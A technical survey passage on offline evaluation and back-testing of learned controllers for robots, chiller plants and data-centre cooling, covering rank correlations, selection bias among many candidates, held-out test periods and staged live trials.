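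Qin and colleagues plotted the estimates against the true values. Some policies with equally poor live results received very different scores, while others scored nearly the same despite very different live results. The researchers suggest that estimating a policy's value is hard when the archive covers so little, and that future methods should try to predict the ranking of policies directly.

Gao, Tu and colleagues (2025) used harsher conditions still in *NeoRL-2*. The existing controllers in its seven simulated tasks were fully deterministic, and the tasks included delayed effects, outside disturbances and safety limits. One task, a simulated fusion device, had only 2,000 rows of training data. The team did not test offline scores, because they considered no existing method stable and consistent enough. Instead, they chose each algorithm's settings by running its policies in the simulator.

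Few learned policies were much better than the controller that had produced the data. Each of the nine learning methods beat it by more than five points in at most three of the seven tasks, on a scale where an expert scores 100. Some policies did far worse than the controller. In a task that penalised unsafe movement, the existing controller scored 74 and one learned policy averaged −422. If candidates in real plants resemble these, a back-test has to find a few modest improvements among many policies that are no better than the existing controller, and reject any disastrous ones.

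### Fifteen grasping models on a real robot

The best-known success on real hardware is *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019), which scored 15 models that choose a robot arm's grasping movements from camera images. Each model was a Q-function, and the arm took the action with the highest estimated value. Seven of the models had trained only in simulation. Live success rates, measured over 714 grasp attempts, ranged from 17% to 91%.

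The offline data were 4,000 earlier attempts on the real robot, with other objects, of which 40% had succeeded. The score that worked best, SoftOPC, is the average Q-value of the recorded steps in successful attempts minus the average over all recorded steps:

$$\text{SoftOPC} = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a) \mid \text{success}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)\big]$$

A model gets a high score if it rates the steps that led to a successful grasp above the others. The score's rank correlation with real success was 0.94, though it does not estimate the success rate itself.

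Temporal-difference error did much worse. Q-learning trains by reducing this error, which is the gap between $Q(s,a)$ and the recorded reward plus the highest Q-value in the next state. Its published rank correlation was 0.48 on the real robot but −0.37 and −0.51 in two simulated versions of the task. Because the sign changed, a team that had calibrated this score in simulation would have ranked the models on the real robot backwards.

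Irpan and colleagues explain why a small temporal-difference error is a poor guide to how well a controller performs. If all the values of a perfect Q-function are positive, squaring them leaves the same action with the highest value in each state, so the robot behaves exactly as before, but the error is no longer zero. A score for ranking controllers should depend on which action gets the highest value, since only that affects the robot.

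With 15 models, the evidence is fairly good but not precise. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.94, while the interval for the correlation of 0.48 includes zero. SoftOPC's correlations were lower in the simulated versions of the task (0.76 and 0.77), and in a video game its correlation fell from 0.75 to 0.58 when the game repeated the previous action at random a quarter of the time. SoftOPC applies only to tasks that end in success or failure, such as a production batch that passes or fails inspection, so it doesn't suit a goal like reducing a cooling plant's energy bill.

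### When the order is right and the score is wrong

An offline score can be split into the live value, an error that all candidates share, and an error of the candidate's own:

$$\hat V_i = V_i + b + e_i$$

The shared error $b$ raises or lowers every score equally, so it affects absolute error but not the order. In the building study by Chen and colleagues, the comfort scores of ten similar candidates were about 14% too high, yet the order was nearly right. The order depends on how large the individual errors are compared with the real differences between candidates. If the live values have standard deviation $\tau$ and the individual errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the correlation between scores and live values is about

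$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\sigma^2}}$$

The expected correlation between offline scores and live results is 0.95 if the real differences between policies are three times as large as the errors in the scores, 0.71 if they are equal, and 0.32 if they are a third as large.

A high correlation can come from a good score or from candidates that are easy to tell apart. The grasping models differed by up to 74 percentage points, and many candidates in the benchmark of Fu and colleagues ranged from random to expert, so even a mediocre score could tell them apart. A plant team usually compares versions of one controller whose energy use differs by a few per cent. Qin and colleagues report that fitted Q evaluation and importance sampling, which did well in the 2021 benchmark, fail when all the candidates perform similarly badly. Before relying on a published rank correlation, a team should check whether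 the policies in that study were as alike as its own.

Ranking candidates correctly also requires their scores to have similar errors. Candidates that stay close to the archive tend to share the same error, which would explain why the ranking worked for the two restrained algorithms in the 2020 study. A candidate that enters a coverage gap has a different error, so a regression can wrongly rank candidate B ahead of candidate A.

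Errors shared by all of a method's scores distort the comparison between a candidate and the existing controller, because the existing controller's figure usually comes from the energy meter. The average error for energy in the building study was 1.84%. On a consumption of 139.4 kWh, that is 2.6 kWh, or about half of candidate A's estimated saving. If the method scores everything too high by that much, A appears to save only about half as much as it does. The team can avoid most of this error by scoring the existing controller with the same method and comparing the two scores.

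### Robot policies in 2026

Much of the recent evidence concerns robot arms that learn by imitating human demonstrations. The usual offline score is validation error, a form of replay that measures how much the policy's actions differ from the human's on demonstrations not used for training.

Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. He trained one kind on two versions of the data, making five groups. He scored 82 saved policies on 25 held-out demonstrations and ran them on a real arm, for 930 attempts in all.

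Within each group, versions with lower error tended to be more successful, with rank correlations from 0.23 to 0.88. But the number of training demonstrations alone predicted success just as well, and among versions trained on the same demonstrations, the error had no detectable relation to success. The error mostly reflected how much data each version had seen, which Cowling already knew. A plant team could likewise check whether its score ranks candidates better than a trivial measure, such as how many months of records each was trained on.

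Offline error was a worse predictor across the five groups. At 200 demonstrations, the rank correlation was −0.90, so groups with lower error generally did worse on the robot. The group with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts. This is partly an artefact, because Cowling measured error over 24 steps for some policies and 100 for others, and errors grow with the number of steps. But two kinds of policy scored over the same 50 steps had almost equal errors (4.98 and 5.11), while their success rates were 38% and 73%.

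The difference came from attempts in which the arm never left its resting position. This was the most common failure in the study and ended 96% of attempts in the worst group. The held-out demonstrations could not reveal it, because the human moved the arm in every one. Some also began with a pause, during which a policy that held still would be scored as correct. When Cowling cut these pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, while the validation error got slightly worse. When he counted only the attempts in which the arm moved, the error predicted success well for one kind of policy (0.81).

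An archive from a cooling plant can have the same gap. If the old rules always kept at least one chiller running on hot days, the archive has no record of a hot afternoon with every chiller off. Replay then cannot show whether a candidate policy that has switched them all off would ever switch one on again.

Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Interval MSE*, try to improve the score by counting errors only at moments that decide the outcome. When a robot moves a bottle, its path through the air can vary a lot without harm, but a small error while gripping the bottle's neck makes the robot fail. Averaging over the whole movement hides that small error among larger, harmless ones. The team had an AI agent watch each demonstration and mark the decisive intervals. They also smoothed the policy's predictions the way the robot does during operation and allowed for small timing differences.

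Researchers tested 27 versions of a policy in a simulator with 49 tasks. The rank correlation with success was 0.87 for the new score and 0.61 for the ordinary error. Choosing by the new score gave the best version, while choosing by the ordinary error gave one whose success rate was 42.5 percentage points lower. Among five versions that differed only in the amount of training data, the rank correlation was 0.70 for the new score and −0.90 for the ordinary error, which put them in almost exactly the reverse order.

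The results on a real arm were mixed. Four tasks, each tested once with new objects and once in new surroundings, gave eight comparisons. The new score picked the best policy in four of them, and the ordinary error did so in two. Each comparison had only four policies, so a random ranking would be perfect one time in 24. The scores were weakest on the two tasks for which different people had recorded the training and validation demonstrations. A policy can then have a large error just because it moves like the people who recorded the training data. Archives from plants where operators worked in shifts could have the same problem.

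Kim and colleagues address the problem that one bad action changes everything after it. They look up how much the recorded actions varied in similar situations and treat deviations within that range as harmless, with a step score $p_t$ of 1. Larger deviations get a lower score. The step scores are then multiplied along the run, and the score for a run of $T$ steps is the average of the running products:

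$$C_t = \prod_{u=1}^{t} p_u \qquad\qquad S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t$$

A large deviation early in the run lowers all the later terms, which makes sense because the policy would probably not have reached the situations recorded after that point.

One experiment disturbed a trained policy in two ways that changed its ordinary error by the same amount, about 2.5%. Small disturbances throughout the task reduced success by 4 percentage points and the new score by 1.4%. Larger disturbances as the policy fitted a lid onto a box reduced success by 40 percentage points and the new score by 53%.

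The main test used policies trained on eight simulated tasks, with ten training runs per task and 12 versions saved from each run. Each score ranked those 12 versions using ten successful recorded runs, and 200 live runs per version gave the true order.

| Source of the recorded runs | New score | Policy's own training loss on those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Human demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Runs of another policy | 0.79 | −0.10 |
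| Runs of that policy with added noise | 0.78 | −0.47 |

The ordinary score became useless or worse when the records came from somewhere other than the training data. In the first row, the new score ranked the best version first in 44% of the training runs, in the top three in 75%, and in the top five in 95%. Random guessing would have given 8%, 25% and 42%. The new score is therefore much more useful to a team that can try three versions than to one that must rely on its first choice. Kim and colleagues also ran 1,800 trials on a real arm, with ten saved versions on each of six tasks, and found that the new score matched live success better than the ordinary ones. They add that it ranks versions but does not estimate a success rate, and that it cannot show whether a policy would recover from a mistake.

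All of these scores reward closeness to the recorded actions, which makes sense when the aim is to imitate a skilled human. But a plant team wants to outperform the existing controller. Candidate A saves energy only in the 540 of 1,000 hours when it differs from that controller, so a score based on imitation would penalize it for its only advantage.

A policy can instead be tested in a realistic simulator. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which success in a simulator carefully matched to the real scene had a correlation of 0.924 with success on real robots, compared with 0.308 for the error in the policy's actions. For a plant, the nearest equivalent is a well-calibrated digital twin.

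Comparisons from commercial systems are rarer. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) back-tested pairs of policies that live A/B tests had already compared, using records from after the training period. Two offline scores, one from fitted Q evaluation, broadly matched the live tests on which policy in each pair was better. The paper does not present either score as an unbiased estimate of the live figures. Policies that reach a live test have usually passed earlier checks, so agreement on such pairs is weak evidence of how the scores would rate a bad policy.

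### The best of twenty candidates

These studies all measure how well scores rank a given set of policies. A separate problem arises when a team reports the winner's score as if it had tested only that policy. Suppose a team back-tests 20 candidates, all exactly as good as the existing controller. Each estimated saving is then pure error, like the 5% that the best of 100 equal settings appeared to save in a fitted plant model. Assume the errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1.1 kWh an hour, which was the standard error of candidate A's saving when every hour counted as independent. The largest of 20 such errors is on average 1.87 standard deviations above zero, so the best candidate will appear to save about 2 kWh an hour, even if every back-test was done correctly.

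The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates, all with no real saving | Average apparent saving of the best | Chance that at least one 95% interval lies above zero | Apparent saving if six hours count as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 kWh | 2.5% | 0 kWh |
| 5 | 1.3 kWh | 12% | 3.1 kWh |
| 20 | 2.1 kWh | 40% | 5.0 kWh |
| 100 | 2.8 kWh | 92% | 6.8 kWh |
| 1,000 | 3.6 kWh | almost certain | 8.7 kWh |

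The last column uses the larger standard error of 2.7 kWh. With that error, the best of 20 candidates with no real saving appears to save 5.0 kWh, almost as much as the 5.4 kWh estimated for candidate A. Whether A's saving is convincing depends on how many other candidates the team scored before reporting it.

This example is extreme because it assumes that the errors are independent and that no candidate really saves energy. Real candidates are scored on the same records and often resemble each other, so their errors are correlated. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75, the apparent saving of the best of 20 candidates is halved, to about 1 kWh. If the errors are independent but the real savings also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1.1 kWh, the winner appears to save 2.9 kWh on average and really saves about half of that. It is still the right candidate to pick,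 but the owner should expect a saving of about 1.5 kWh.

Investors know this problem well, because a computer can test thousands of trading rules on the same price history. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) apply similar arithmetic to the Sharpe ratio, which is a strategy's average return above a safe investment divided by the variability of that return. A strategy with no skill has a true ratio of zero, but its annual ratio measured over five years of data has a standard deviation of about 0.45. The best of 45 such strategies will have a measured ratio of about 1, which many investors would consider good. They therefore warn against trying more than 45 independent variations on five years of data. They also criticise the habit of publishing a back-test without saying how many versions came before it.

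Engineers back-testing plant policies have two advantages over traders. Warmer water reduces a chiller's power for physical reasons that will still hold next year, while a real pattern in prices can vanish once enough people trade on it. Engineers can also reject a winning candidate whose saving makes no physical sense. But a trader's orders would usually have had little effect on past prices, so a financial back-test has less trouble with missing outcomes. A plant's score can contain errors from gaps in the archive's coverage as well as from selection luck.

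The most reliable remedy is a test period that nobody uses until the team has chosen its candidate. If the team picks the best of the 20 worthless candidates on the first 500 hours of the archive and scores it again on the last 500, the apparent saving is 2.9 kWh in the first half and zero on average in the second. The first figure is this high partly because errors are larger on half the archive. The chance of a falsely positive interval falls from 40% back to 2.5%. However, the test is less precise, since the saving has to exceed about 3 kWh in the second half to be clearly positive, compared with 2.2 kWh for a single candidate on the full archive.

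The test period can be used only once. If the chosen policy fails and the team adjusts the reward and tests again on the same 500 hours, those hours have become part of the selection. A gap of a day or more between the selection and test periods prevents one humid spell from affecting both. A separate test period removes only selection luck. Qin and colleagues chose their policies on a separate test archive and still picked poor ones because the scoring methods were wrong.

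Scoring fewer candidates also helps. A team can first discard candidates for reasons unrelated to the energy score, such as too much time in coverage gaps, recommendations that break a limit, or settings that swing back and forth in the learned plant model. Going from 100 candidates to five this way reduces the part of the winner's score expected to come from luck from 2.8 to 1.3 kWh. The count should include everything the team compared by score: training runs with different random seeds, versions saved at different times, reward weights, and changes to the scoring method itself.

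If the team has already scored many candidates and has no unused data left, it can raise the standard of proof. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted chance of a false positive by the number of candidates. With 20 candidates, each needs a 99.75% interval instead of a 95% one, so an estimated saving must exceed 3.3 kWh instead of 2.2 to count as positive. Candidate A's 5.4 kWh would pass if the hours are independent. If six hours carry only as much information as one independent hour, the threshold is 8.1 kWh and A fails. The correction is stricter than necessary when the candidates resemble each other, but it doesn't require knowing how similar they are.

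In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey and colleagues propose a way to measure the problem instead of correcting for it. Adapted to a plant, the procedure has four steps:

1. Cut the year into eight blocks of about six weeks and score every candidate on each block.
2. Choose four of the blocks and find the candidate with the best average score on them.
3. Look up that candidate's place among all the candidates on the other four blocks.
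4. Repeat this for all 70 ways of choosing four blocks out of eight.

If the winner ranks in the worse half on the other blocks in about half of the 70 cases, choosing by the score is no better than choosing at random. If this almost never happens, the score reflects a difference between candidates that persists across the year. That difference can still be an error, such as a sensor bias that favoured the same candidate all year.

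Researchers who propose new scores face the same temptation as teams that propose new controllers, because they can adjust a score until it agrees with the live results they already have. Kim and colleagues tested how much their own score depends on such adjustment. The rank correlation averaged 0.80 when they adjusted the settings to each simulated task and 0.69 when they used one shared group of settings for all tasks. A plant team with no live results to adjust to should expect something closer to the lower figure, and probably less, since its plant was not among the tasks that produced the shared settings.

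## Which risks are left for live trials?

Even a back-test score from records held out from selection describes the plant as it was under the old controller. After the candidate policy takes over, the equipment, the weather and the controller itself keep changing, and the candidate's own actions cause some of that change.

### What changes once the candidate is in charge

Luo and colleagues note that chillers lose efficiency over months or years until the next cleaning, and such changes can be as large as the savings at stake. In the invented plant, the existing controller used 139.4 kWh an hour in the archive, and the back-test put candidate A at 134. If dirt has added 4% to energy use by the time A goes live, A will use 139.4 kWh an hour. A manager who compares this with the archive will see no saving, although A is working as predicted. If technicians instead clean the chillers just before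 the trial and cut energy use by 4%, a candidate that saves nothing will appear to save as much as the back-test predicted for A. A live trial therefore needs a baseline measured during the same weeks.

Engineers can change the control software or recalibrate the sensors, as they did at Luo and colleagues' plants, and the machines may then respond differently to the same recommendation.

Weather and load can go outside the recorded range. Some chiller plants have a second operating mode, free cooling, in which cold outdoor air cools the water and the compressors stay off. This mode has its own settings and limits, and a controller trained only on summer records will not have learned them. A new tenant or a hotter summer can also push the load above the highest in the archive.

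The candidate also moves the plant into states that the old controller rarely produced. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports this in a server room of a commercial data centre in China. Temperatures in one hot aisle, a corridor that collects the servers' exhaust air, clustered around 29 and 31.5 °C under the old controllers and around 30 °C under the learned one. That shift was harmless, but the higher afternoon loads that candidate A's warmer water might cause would be less welcome.

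Finally, data from the controller's own operation replace the archived data. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day, so by the third month of a trial the controller was no longer the one they had tested before the start. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (Alves, Laurentino and colleagues, 2026) points out that offline evaluation scores a fixed rule, while the behaviour of a policy that keeps learning depends on its own history. The paper uses the logs of finished randomised trials to decide whether an adaptive trial is worth running, and treats the offline scores as a way to screen candidates, with no guarantee that the live ranking will match.

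### From running in parallel to controlling a few machines

After replay, the next step is usually to run the candidate in parallel without letting it act, as in the hotel project described earlier. This tests the data connection, the units and the speed of the calculation. Luo and colleagues' controller, for example, had one minute in every five to score its 100,000 combinations of settings.

Comparing the two controllers' choices can also reveal badly written limits. Luo and colleagues did this regularly during live control. Several times they found the old program using settings that the learned controller would have chosen if the limits had allowed it. They then worked with Trane, which supplied the building management systems, to relax the limits. At other times the limits contradicted each other and left no allowed action.

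A learned controller's actions first affect its readings when it runs real machines, and a team can start with a few. The data centre's operator at first let Zhan and colleagues control 4 of the 10 or 11 air-cooling units in each room, while the old controllers ran the rest. If the learned controller cools too little, the neighbouring units can make up for it. This protects the servers but can hide a fault that would appear once the learned controller ran every unit. A trial on a few units should therefore measure the whole room's energy use, as this one did.

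### Limits, fallback and corrected actions

Luo and colleagues' controller had to respect 59 limits on its settings and 24 on the plant's readings. It could check the settings before sending a command, but it could only predict the readings, because they depend on how the plant responds. In one of the trials it kept within the limits on readings about as often as the old program, which also broke some of them.

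Besides the automatic return to the old program, either company could switch the learned controller off whenever its recommendations made them uncomfortable. These fallbacks can bias the comparison of energy use. If the old program tends to take over on the hottest afternoons, it runs the plant during the hours that need the most energy, and the learned controller looks more efficient than it is. Matching hours by weather and load reduces this bias, and assigning each day's total energy use to the controller scheduled for that day avoids it.

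A softer safeguard corrects each action before the plant receives it. The group behind HOFLON, the controller that penalises unfamiliar actions, tested this in 2025 on a simulated reactor that makes polymer. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, fitted a model $\hat c(s,a)$ to the archive that predicts how far the reactor will be from its targets for concentration and temperature. At each step, they move the policy's action a little in the direction that lowers this predicted cost:

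$$a' = \pi(s) - \eta\,\frac{\partial \hat c(s,a)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=\pi(s)}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. They designed the network so that, in any given state, the predicted cost is a convex function of the action. Such a function has no false valleys in which the correction could get stuck.

The table shows average scores over 100 runs of each of three tasks, on a scale where 0 is the worst archived run and 100 the best.

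| Controller | Start-up | Change to a lower grade | Change to a higher grade | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 41.2 | 72.6 | 4.7 | 39.5 |
| Imitation, corrected | 66.2 | 80.8 | 66.9 | 71.3 |
| Implicit Q-learning | 98.6 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 92.0 |
| Implicit Q-learning, corrected | 96.7 | 90.4 | 88.9 | 92.3 |

The correction greatly improved the weak controller but hardly changed the strong one's average score. During start-up, however, it raised the strong controller's worst score from 72.7 to 81.1 while slightly lowering its average. An ordinary network predicted the cost more accurately than the convex one (an average error of 0.47, against 2.20) but gave less reliable corrections, and the two models' corrections to the coolant temperature often went in opposite directions.

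The cost model comes from the same archive as the policy, so it has the same gaps. Durkin and colleagues also had to tune the step size, because large steps made the reactor overshoot. Tuning it in a real plant would use up trial time. The corrected policy is a new controller, so a back-test should score that version.

### Alternating days at two cooling plants

The two trials by Luo and colleagues are the clearest comparison of a learned controller with a conventional one on running chiller plants. In each three-month trial, the learned controller and the old program ran on alternate days, so both operated in similar weather. Because a week has an odd number of days, strict alternation also means that both run equally often on each day of the week.

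The analysis had four steps:

1. Drop the first two hours after each handover, when the plant still shows the effect of the previous controller.
2. Sort the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and building load.
3. Compare the two controllers' energy use within each group.
4. Average the differences, weighted by the time the plant spent in each group.

Grouping hours by load matters when one controller runs on easier days. Suppose that in a trial at the invented plant, load was high for 30% of candidate A's hours and 45% of the existing controller's. A would average 123 kWh an hour and the existing controller 145, an apparent saving of 22 kWh an hour. But A saves 10 kWh an hour at low load and nothing at high load. Since 62.5% of all hours were at low load, the real saving is 6.25 kWh an hour.

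The learned controller saved about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Alternating the controllers for three months gives each about 45 days. Suppose daily averages in the invented plant vary by 7 kWh after adjusting for weather and load, as in the earlier case where energy use stays similar for hours at a time. The trial would then reliably detect a saving of about 4 kWh, or 3%, and savings of 9% and 13% would be much too large to attribute to chance.

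Systematic errors are harder to dismiss. Two hours is enough time for the water in the pipes to adjust but may be too short for the building. If a building loses a tenth of its remaining extra warmth each hour, 81% is left after two hours. A controller that lets rooms warm up would then leave some of the cooling for the other controller to do the next day. Matching by load also has a weakness, because the load is the heat the plant removes. A controller that cools less records a lower load, so the analysis compares its hours with hours that needed less energy. The limits on readings kept occupants equally comfortable, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

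Engineers had retuned the old program before the trials to prepare the plants for the learned controller. Luo and colleagues conclude that the savings over an average plant would probably be higher than 9% to 13%. That is plausible, but part of the extra saving would come from the retuning, which an owner could do without a learned controller.

The savings also grew during the trial. The team suggests three causes: more data, software fixes, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. The trial results are not enough to separate their effects. The controller saved most in cool weather and at low load, and less when the equipment ran close to capacity. Owners in hot climates can therefore expect smaller savings, and three months of results are a poor guide to savings over a full year.

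### From four cooling units to all of them

Zhan and Zhu had also worked on the power-station controller that operators tested for 60 to 90 minutes at a time. Their data-centre programme ran for over 2,000 hours in total between January and December 2024. The team had 15 to 20 months of records for each of two server rooms, and chose the models for live control by evaluating them offline and inspecting their recommendations. The controller set the fan speed and the water valve of each air-cooling unit every five minutes. To avoid sudden movements, the team sent each unit the average of the latest five recommendations.

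The table shows the energy used by all the cooling units in a room as a share of the energy used by its servers, so lower is better.

| Units under the learned controller | Dates in 2024 | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 and 6 May | 4.42%, 4.32% | 6.03%, 6.04% |
| 4 | 7 to 9 May | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 6 | 23 to 29 September | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| All | 11 to 12 November (A), 30 October to 1 November (B) | 3.40% | 4.85% |

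The improvements of 14% to 21% that Zhan and colleagues calculate cover only the units that blow cold air into the rooms, not the chillers and pumps that supply the cold water. In room A, the units drew about 24 kW under the old controllers, while the servers drew 550 kW, so the saving with all units was 4 to 5 kW. The learned controller ran the fans more slowly and opened the water valves slightly wider, which could have moved some of the work to the pumps. The team found no noticeable change in the pumps' frequency or the water temperature after the takeover, but two rooms may be too small a part of a large data centre for a change to show.

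The team compared the autumn runs with seven and a half hours of data from the old controllers on 6 May, six months before the last runs, instead of alternating the old and learned controllers. The servers also drew 3% to 5% more power in the final runs than on that day. The cooling units' consumption in kilowatts fell by about 17% in both rooms, a little less than the 20% and 21% calculated from the ratios. In a longer test with four units in room B, the learned controller ran from 17 June to 1 July and the old controllers from 2 to 16 July. The learned controller had the lower ratio at every server load, by a wider margin at high loads, but that difference would include the effect of anything else that changed around 1 July.

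The autumn takeovers are better evidence. In both rooms, the ratio fell clearly when the learned controller began controlling all units, while the server load stayed stable. Seasons and equipment change little in two days, so the controller is the most likely cause.

In 2,000 hours, the team observed no violation of the 25 °C limit for the cold aisles, from which the servers draw their air. By the rule of three, a common rule of thumb, if an event does not occur in $n$ independent trials, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Here that limit is one hour in 670, so the record is compatible with a breach roughly every four weeks. The evidence is weaker than this calculation implies, because the hours were not independent and the old controllers still ran most of the units for much of the programme.

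Since the operator tolerated no temperature violations, the team compared its controller with rival methods on a small testbed of 22 real servers and one cooling unit. Each method ran for six hours at each of three server loads, with a stricter limit of 22 °C. Two rivals saved energy but broke the limit. One was a reinforcement learning method designed for data centres, and the other was conservative Q-learning, which is cautious about unfamiliar actions. The team's own controller had no violations.

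Small differences between such short runs mean little. In another test, the team gave three versions of its controller different penalties for high temperatures. The version with the largest penalty was the least efficient at low server load and the most efficient at high load. These differences, about 5% between the best and worst versions at each load, look like chance.

### Testing candidates or training them further

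Live hours are scarce, and a team can spend them on measuring its candidates or on improving them. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, study how to divide a fixed number of live steps between the two. They trained 16 candidates on archived data for each of 23 simulated tasks, mostly in robotics, and allowed a million live steps. A round consisted of 4,000 steps of further training for one candidate and 1,000 steps of evaluation, which gave 200 rounds. After one round for each candidate, their method fits a straight line to a candidate's latest scores and extrapolates it. The next round goes to the candidate with the smallest value of

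$$\frac{v^* - \tilde v_i}{\tilde s_i}$$

where $v^*$ is the best score so far, $\tilde v_i$ the forecast for candidate $i$ and $\tilde s_i$ the uncertainty of that forecast. This candidate needs the least luck to set a new record. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 100 that of the best version anyone could have picked with hindsight.

| Use of the live steps | 1,000,000 steps | 750,000 steps |
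|---|---|---|
| Random candidate, no further training | 16.3 | 16.4 |
| Best candidate, no further training | 28.6 | 28.9 |
| Train one random candidate | 64.3 | 63.2 |
| Train all candidates equally | 63.1 | 60.8 |
| Choose a candidate for each round | 82.3 | 76.6 |

The method did poorly on tasks where no candidate improved for a long time, because it used up the budget switching between candidates. Further training also made some candidates worse, which a team would miss if it measured them only at the start.

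Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of the method in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets*. They found that offline scores from fitted Q evaluation could be far off but often correlated with the true values, so they used them only to decide the order in which to try the candidates. The later version leaves the scores out because of their limited accuracy and tries every candidate once.

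A plant could not copy these experiments directly. At one step every five minutes, a million steps take nine and a half years, while a three-month trial has about 26,000. Simulated robots can also fall over without damage. A plant team would have to narrow its list to two or three candidates before the trial and restrict further training to settings within the plant's limits. The winner's score is the highest of many noisy evaluations, so the team should measure it again before reporting it to the owner.

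### Collecting data for the next back-test

A learned controller that always chooses the settings it rates best produces an archive with little variation, like the old program's. To prevent this, Luo and colleagues' controller made an exploratory choice in 5% of steps, or about 14 times a day. It measured uncertainty by the spread of predictions from ten networks with different starting weights. Uncertainty lowered the score of a combination of settings in ordinary steps and raised it in exploratory steps, when the controller drew at random with a strong preference for the best scores. In exploring, it therefore tried settings that looked promising but unfamiliar, and only those that had passed the checks on limits.

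Very little variation in the setpoint would have filled the gap in the invented archive. If the existing controller had set 8 °C in a random 5% of its 400 high-load hours, the archive would contain 20 records of the combination that candidate B needs. If the hours are independent and the standard deviation is 15 kWh, 20 records would be enough to reliably detect a difference of about 10 kWh between the two setpoints, and so a saving at high load as large as the one at low load.

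*Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (the 2026 paper whose ten-action example appeared earlier) works out how to vary the logged actions so that a later weighted score is as accurate as possible. If nobody knows the candidate or the likely results, choosing all actions equally often minimises the worst possible error. This is no use for a plant with twelve settings, where most combinations are wasteful or unsafe. If the team knows the candidate and it is deterministic, as most industrial controllers are, the best way to collect data for the back-test is to run the candidate itself, which is a live trial.

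Suppose the team expects to compare four candidates. At high load, three would set 6 °C and the fourth would set 8 °C, and the two settings use roughly the same energy. To minimise the average error over the four scores, the team should use each setting in proportion to the square root of the share of candidates that would choose it. The square roots of 0.75 and 0.25 are 0.87 and 0.5, so the plant should run at 8 °C in about 37% of high-load hours. The less popular setting gets more than 25% of the hours because estimates from few records are so imprecise.

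These results assume that one decision has no effect on the next, as when a website picks an item for each visitor. In a building, an hour at 8 °C can leave heat behind for the following hour at 6 °C. An engineer can reduce the problem by holding each randomly chosen setting for several hours and ignoring the first part of each period, but this leaves fewer independent records.
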